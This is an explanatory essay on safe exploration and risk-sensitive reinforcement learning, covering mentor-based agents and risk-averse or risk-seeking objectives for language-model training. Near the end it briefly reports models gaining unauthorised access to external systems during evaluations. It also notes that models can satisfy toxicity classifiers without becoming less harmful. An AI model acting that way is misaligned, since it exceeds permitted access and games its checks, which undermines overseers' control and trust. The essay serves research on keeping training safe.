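Like the "try everything" argument, the proof uses an imagined environment, but this one contains a bad surprise. For any such event, the agent's models include a "disaster model", which matches the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, the disaster model and the true model predict the same data, so no evidence can make the disaster model less probable relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent therefore keeps considering the disaster model. Any policy that would immediately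 cause the event then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either prefers another policy or defers to the mentor.

If w is the prior probability of the disaster model, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Cohen and Hutter write w as a product of two factors. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. They point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability of the true model. The disaster model's probability would rise with it, but the ratio between the two would stay the same, and the prior may have made that ratio very small.

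The theorem allows the mentor to cause the event, so it is unlikely ever to happen only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to zero. These results require that the agent's models include the mentor's true policy and that the mentor be available whenever the agent asks.

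Nobody can run this agent as defined, except with very simple sets of models. It would have to update the probabilities of an enormous, possibly infinite set of programs and then find the best policy for the worst of them. The results about the mentor hold only in the limit, so they do not show how many times the agent will ask before it becomes independent.

### How a wider belief can freeze the agent

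Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids the problem of zero probabilities by including a disaster model for every sufficiently simple event. But if β is very high, the agent may at first see a disastrous worst case in every option. Even a familiar action can look dangerous, because taking it for the thousandth time is also unprecedented. The agent then defers to its mentor, without whom it would have no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter prove that this total pessimism occurs only finitely often, assuming the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum. They also cite Gaskett (2003), who found in experiments that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

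A CVaR agent can freeze in the same way. Suppose the designer of the five-step example adds an unspecified hazard in case they missed something, and gives it a probability of 0.5%, taken from the good environment's probability. If the hazard is present, both trying and probing return −100. With α = 0.11 and an otherwise correct belief, the CVaR of probing falls from 2.6 to −3.7, so the agent stays safe and never finds out that the hazard doesn't exist. A probability of just over 0.2% is enough to cause this, whereas a risk-neutral agent would keep trying the unknown action until the hazard's probability reached about 29%.

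The designer therefore has to decide how much probability to give to hazards that nobody has described. If the probability is too small, the agent ignores them, and if it is too large, the agent stops exploring. I don't think there is a principled way to choose this probability using the model alone, which is the main reason to bring in outside information.

### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

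*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over environments. The agent faces T situations in turn, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The aim is for both the total regret and the fraction of situations in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

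The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor. To apply this knowledge to new situations, it relies on local generalisation, the assumption that if the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in a similar situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into many sections and choose the safe action independently in each, so the agent learns nothing about one section from answers in another.

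Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and two actions, with L = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each wrong action then has an average catastrophe risk of 0.000025. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One standard measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. If it is finite, the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in any small region. The algorithm combines two rules:

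- It predicts the mentor's action from a weighted set of candidate policies. It occasionally asks at random and lowers the weights of policies that predicted wrongly.
- Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a sufficiently similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks.

The first rule limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits the harm each one can do. Together, they make total regret and the rate of asking approach zero.

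In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to MDPs with irreversible transitions, infinitely many states and no resets. The agent must now earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. They use the stricter definition of regret, with the mentor as the benchmark, and prove that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also keeps this regret low. A mistake in a familiar state changes the probabilities of the next states only slightly, so it is unlikely to send the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone.

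For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The average regret per step and the rate of asking therefore go to zero, but the table shows how slowly the second does so if the omitted factors are set to 1.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
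|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These figures come from an upper bound, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. The bound is weak because the agent may have to ask in every region of the space, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data could improve the bound considerably.

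Both papers are theoretical, and Plaut and colleagues write that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. One obstacle is that the agent has to measure perfectly how similar two states are, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation. They give the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the spots as similar. The agent would then act confidently when it should have asked for help, much like an agent whose prior leaves out a hazard. Without a prior, the similarity measure can therefore be misspecified instead, although recognizing an unfamiliar situation may be easier than listing everything that could go wrong in it.

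### Mentors who are wrong, slow or absent

The guarantees in this section are relative to the mentor's performance. If a mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, they have a 63% chance of causing at least one over 1,000 rounds. An agent that does equally well has no regret, but is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

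Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches the agent and intervenes may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry out such a sequence. I think it is therefore safer for the agent to ask what the mentor would do than to ask permission for an action it has chosen itself. But the agent then learns little about good actions the mentor never takes. If the mentor in the five-step example always stays safe, an agent that gets a return of 0 in every run already matches the mentor.

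The theorems also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to understand the situation and take over. An agent driving that car needs either a safe way to wait or the ability to foresee an unfamiliar situation and ask for help before reaching it. Waiting may itself be an irreversible mistake for an agent that can't stop, such as one flying an aircraft.

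When no mentor is available, an agent could still learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning. Their current model can't represent this because the agent gets feedback only from the mentor.

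## Risk attitudes and exploration in language-model training

Language models learn much of their reasoning from exercises in which a mistake does no harm, so they can explore without a mentor. In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), a longer block of text or a call to a tool such as a web browser. In exercises with known answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Appending text has only one possible result, so the transition function is known as long as the model only writes.

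Exploration here means trying different answers or reasoning steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that it comes mainly from choosing tokens at random. Exploration is difficult because only the final answer earns a reward, so the model must produce a complete correct solution by chance before it can learn from one. *SPS* (2026) counts training as exploration only if it raises the probability of correct solutions that the model was previously unlikely to produce.

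The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%.

### Reasoning as a Bayes-adaptive problem

Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and go back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning does not explain why backtracking helps. If the environment is known, the best policy goes straight to the answer, and a wrong attempt only wastes tokens. A model can also score well in training by memorising answers. When they limited responses to 32 tokens, the model learned to skip the reasoning and matched the training accuracy it reached with a 1,024-token limit, but it generalised poorly.

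They therefore treat each question as a BAMDP in which the unknown is the reward function, that is, which answer is correct. Their algorithm, BARL, does the following for each training question:

1. The model writes five solutions. Their final answers, together with the correct one from the answer key, are the hypotheses.
2. BARL divides each solution into steps of 128 tokens. After every step, it measures how likely the model would be to give each candidate answer if it had to stop there.
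3. The reward r for a step is the increase in the probability of the correct answer. Hypothesis i predicts a different reward, rᵢ, which is the increase in the probability of its own answer.
4. BARL weights each hypothesis by the model's current probability of that answer, multiplied by exp(−Σ|r − rᵢ|), where the sum covers all earlier steps.
5. It averages the value of the next step over the hypotheses with these weights, and training makes steps with high values more likely.

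Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and B is correct. The first step raises the model's probability of A from 0.3 to 0.7 and lowers that of B from 0.3 to 0.2. The reward is −0.1, but under hypothesis A it would have been +0.4, so A's weight is 0.7 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.42, compared with 0.2 for B. Normalizing these weights gives a belief in A of 0.68, whereas the model's own probabilities would give 0.78. A further step towards A would widen the mismatch, which makes switching to B more attractive.

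The list of hypotheses used in training always includes the correct one, which comes from the answer key. The model has no answer key or rewards when it answers a new question, so it must already have learned to recognise from the text alone when to abandon an approach.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than one without memory. In their proof, with 1,024 possible answers, a memoryless policy succeeds 1 time in 1,024, while the adaptive policy always succeeds because it rules out each answer that fails. But only the adaptive policy gets to try again. A memoryless policy that guesses at random succeeds 63% of the time if it also gets 1,024 attempts. Memory still helps, but its advantage in this example is far from exponential.

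The benefit is clearer in a small experiment where an agent had to produce a rewarded sequence of three symbols within 29 steps, and the test sequence differed from those in training. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training sequences and failed the test. One trained with BARL learned to switch to untried sequences, and did better still when its hypotheses included only sequences that repeat one symbol.

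The main tests used four sets of mathematics problems. The standard baseline, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. A second baseline used the same step-by-step reward as BARL without its belief over hypotheses.

| Model | GRPO | Step reward without a belief | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
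| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

The belief added 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points to average accuracy, a small gain given that the averages varied by up to 0.4 points between training runs. The token savings were larger. In tests with the smallest model, BARL needed up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than the second baseline. How often a model reconsidered its approach was only weakly related to its accuracy.

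Like VariBAD, BARL maximises the expected return and is therefore risk-neutral.

### Risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives for hard questions

Ordinary training can raise pass@1 while pass@k stagnates or falls, because it mainly reinforces solutions that the model already finds likely. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, deliberately use a risk-seeking objective to widen exploration. For each question, their algorithm, RS-GRPO, maximises

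(1/β) · log E[e^(βr)]

This is the entropic risk measure with a positive β instead of a negative one. As β grows, the objective moves from the average reward towards the highest reward among the possible answers. The table shows how strongly a question influences training when the model samples 16 answers. Each entry is the sum of the absolute values of the 16 answers' advantages. An answer's advantage determines how much training raises or lowers its probability.

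| Correct answers out of 16 | Risk-averse, β = −2 | Average reward | Risk-seeking, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The risk-seeking objective gives more weight to rare successes on hard questions. If all 16 answers are wrong, none of the three objectives provides a signal.

In a test with 100 options, the policy started near an option with a reward of 0.6, although another had a reward of 1.0. The policy stayed with the first option when trained on the average reward, but found the better one when trained with β of at least 4. Very large values of β slowed learning. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2 for language models.

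On six sets of mathematics problems, RS-GRPO raised the average pass@32 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 37.5% under GRPO to 42.0%, with almost no change in pass@1. For Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@32 rose from 48.1% to 53.1% and pass@1 from 27.7% to 30.3%. But for two of the five models, RS-GRPO did not improve pass@k over the original model, before GRPO training, when k was large. It also made answers to some easy questions less reliable. In one comparison, 3% of questions went from always correct under GRPO to mostly correct under RS-GRPO, while 1% moved the other way.

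Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, pursue the same goal with an objective they call risk-averse. They combine answers to five different questions into a bundle, which scores between 0 and 5. The worst fifth of bundles gets extra weight, the middle three fifths get normal weight and the best fifth gets none:

(1 + ω) · 0.2 · CVaR(0.2) + 0.6 · (average of the middle three fifths)

Here ω is the extra weight. Bundling matters because the score for a single answer is only 0 or 1. Without bundling, the average on two easier test sets fell from 68.25% to 65.80%, below GRPO's 66.55%. Bundling also lets a question with only wrong answers affect training, although the resulting signal does not show which wrong answer came closest.

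RiskPO averaged 46.65% on six harder sets, compared with 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, and 40.41% for GRPO. The lead over DAPO is less secure than it looks, because three additional correct answers on the two sets from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, account for 60% of it.

RiskPO is labelled risk-averse and RS-GRPO risk-seeking because they apply risk measures to different outcomes. RiskPO compares scores across questions, so its worst outcomes come mainly from hard questions. RS-GRPO compares answers to a single question, so its best outcome on a hard question is a rare correct answer. Both therefore shift training towards hard questions. Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of RiskPO's objective, which favours high-scoring bundles. It learned faster at first but stalled at about 54% on one test set, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.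 In both methods, "risk" refers to low scores rather than harm.

### Fine-tuning against the most harmful outputs

A third group of methods uses risk aversion to prevent harmful text. These methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response and a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) maximise the CVaR of the scores rather than their average. Their algorithm, RA-RLHF, first trains on every response so that the model also learns from successes. It then gradually narrows each batch to the lowest-scoring responses, many of which come from toxic prompts.

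RA-RLHF needs a separate model for every α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes α as an input, so the user can change α without retraining. The method uses the primal form of CVaR, with a second network that predicts the threshold for each prompt and α. This avoids the decomposition that Hau and colleagues refuted.

The experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, trained to continue texts without toxicity and to complete film reviews in a positive tone. Classifiers scored the responses as probabilities. The table compares the worst 20% of responses with the worst 80%, which is closer to the overall average.

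| Training | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Positive tone, worst 20% | Positive tone, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.083 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Single model, α set to match the column | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

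For toxicity, greater caution improved the worst outcomes and made the others almost no worse. For film reviews, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the score for the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The single model did about as well as separate models, although it was not trained on α = 0.2 or 0.8.

At least one of the film-review figures must be wrong. For the model with α = 0.9, Liu and colleagues report a CVaR of 0.49 at level 0.4 and 0.89 at level 0.8, which would require an average probability of 1.29 for the responses between those levels. The scores also have standard deviations of about 0.25 over five training runs, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

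The classifiers are another weakness, because a model can learn to satisfy them without becoming less harmful. As a partial check, Liu and colleagues had another language model judge the responses. It also rated the single model about as highly as separate models trained for each level.

These methods do not limit harm during training, because they depend on the model producing toxic responses that the algorithm can score and discourage. This is acceptable as long as nobody outside the training process sees or acts on those responses.

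### When an attempt has consequences

A wrong answer in a mathematics exercise does no harm, so the trainer can discard 31 failures to keep one success. When the model uses a live tool, every attempt takes effect, including those the trainer discards. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of doing damage, the chance of at least one harmful attempt in 32 is about 28%.

A risk-seeking objective is especially unsuitable in this setting. Suppose one method of using a tool succeeds 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and causes damage 10% of the time, for a reward of −10. Another method succeeds 10% of the time and never causes damage. All other attempts earn 0. The average rewards are −0.8 and 0.1, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the harmless method. A risk-seeking agent with β = 2 values the methods at 0.39 and 0.25, so it chooses the harmful one. Lowering the reward for damage to −1,000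 would not change this, because e^(βr) is already almost zero at r = −10.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described models gaining unauthorised access to outside computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic later wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems in internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

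No developer appears to have published a frontier training run that uses a Bayes-adaptive risk-averse objective, although unpublished ones may exist. The research described here used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and no method combined RA-RLHF's risk aversion with BARL's belief about which environment the agent is in.

To combine risk aversion with Bayes-adaptive learning, a designer would have to specify a belief over environments, a scale for losses and a risk level. Suppose an agent is unsure whether a system is a simulation or live. Acting at once returns 1 if the system is a simulation but does damage if it is live. Asking first takes time, so it always returns 0.5.

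| Probability that the system is live | Return from damage | α | CVaR of acting at once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −20 | 1 | 0.79 | Act |
| 0.01 | −20 | 0.1 | −1.1 | Ask |
| 0.01 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Act |
| 0.001 | −20 | 0.1 | 0.79 | Act |

Starting from the second row, changing any one of the three numbers is enough to make the agent act.

I think the belief would be the hardest part to specify. In BARL, the hypotheses are a handful of candidate answers that always include the correct one, taken from the answer key. An agent with tools would need hypotheses about which systems are real, what it has permission to do and which actions it can undo, and it would not plan for any hazard missing from them. Estimating the uncertainty is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of value ensemble before settling on candidate answers, but neither captured epistemic uncertainty,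 probably because the members shared most of their parameters.

The designer would also have to decide which set of outcomes α applies to, since the worst tenth of responses to one prompt differs from the worst tenth across all prompts or environments. Even a well-specified objective would not make the first training runs safe, because the model becomes cautious only after training has changed its behaviour. Until then, safety depends on keeping its actions away from live systems.
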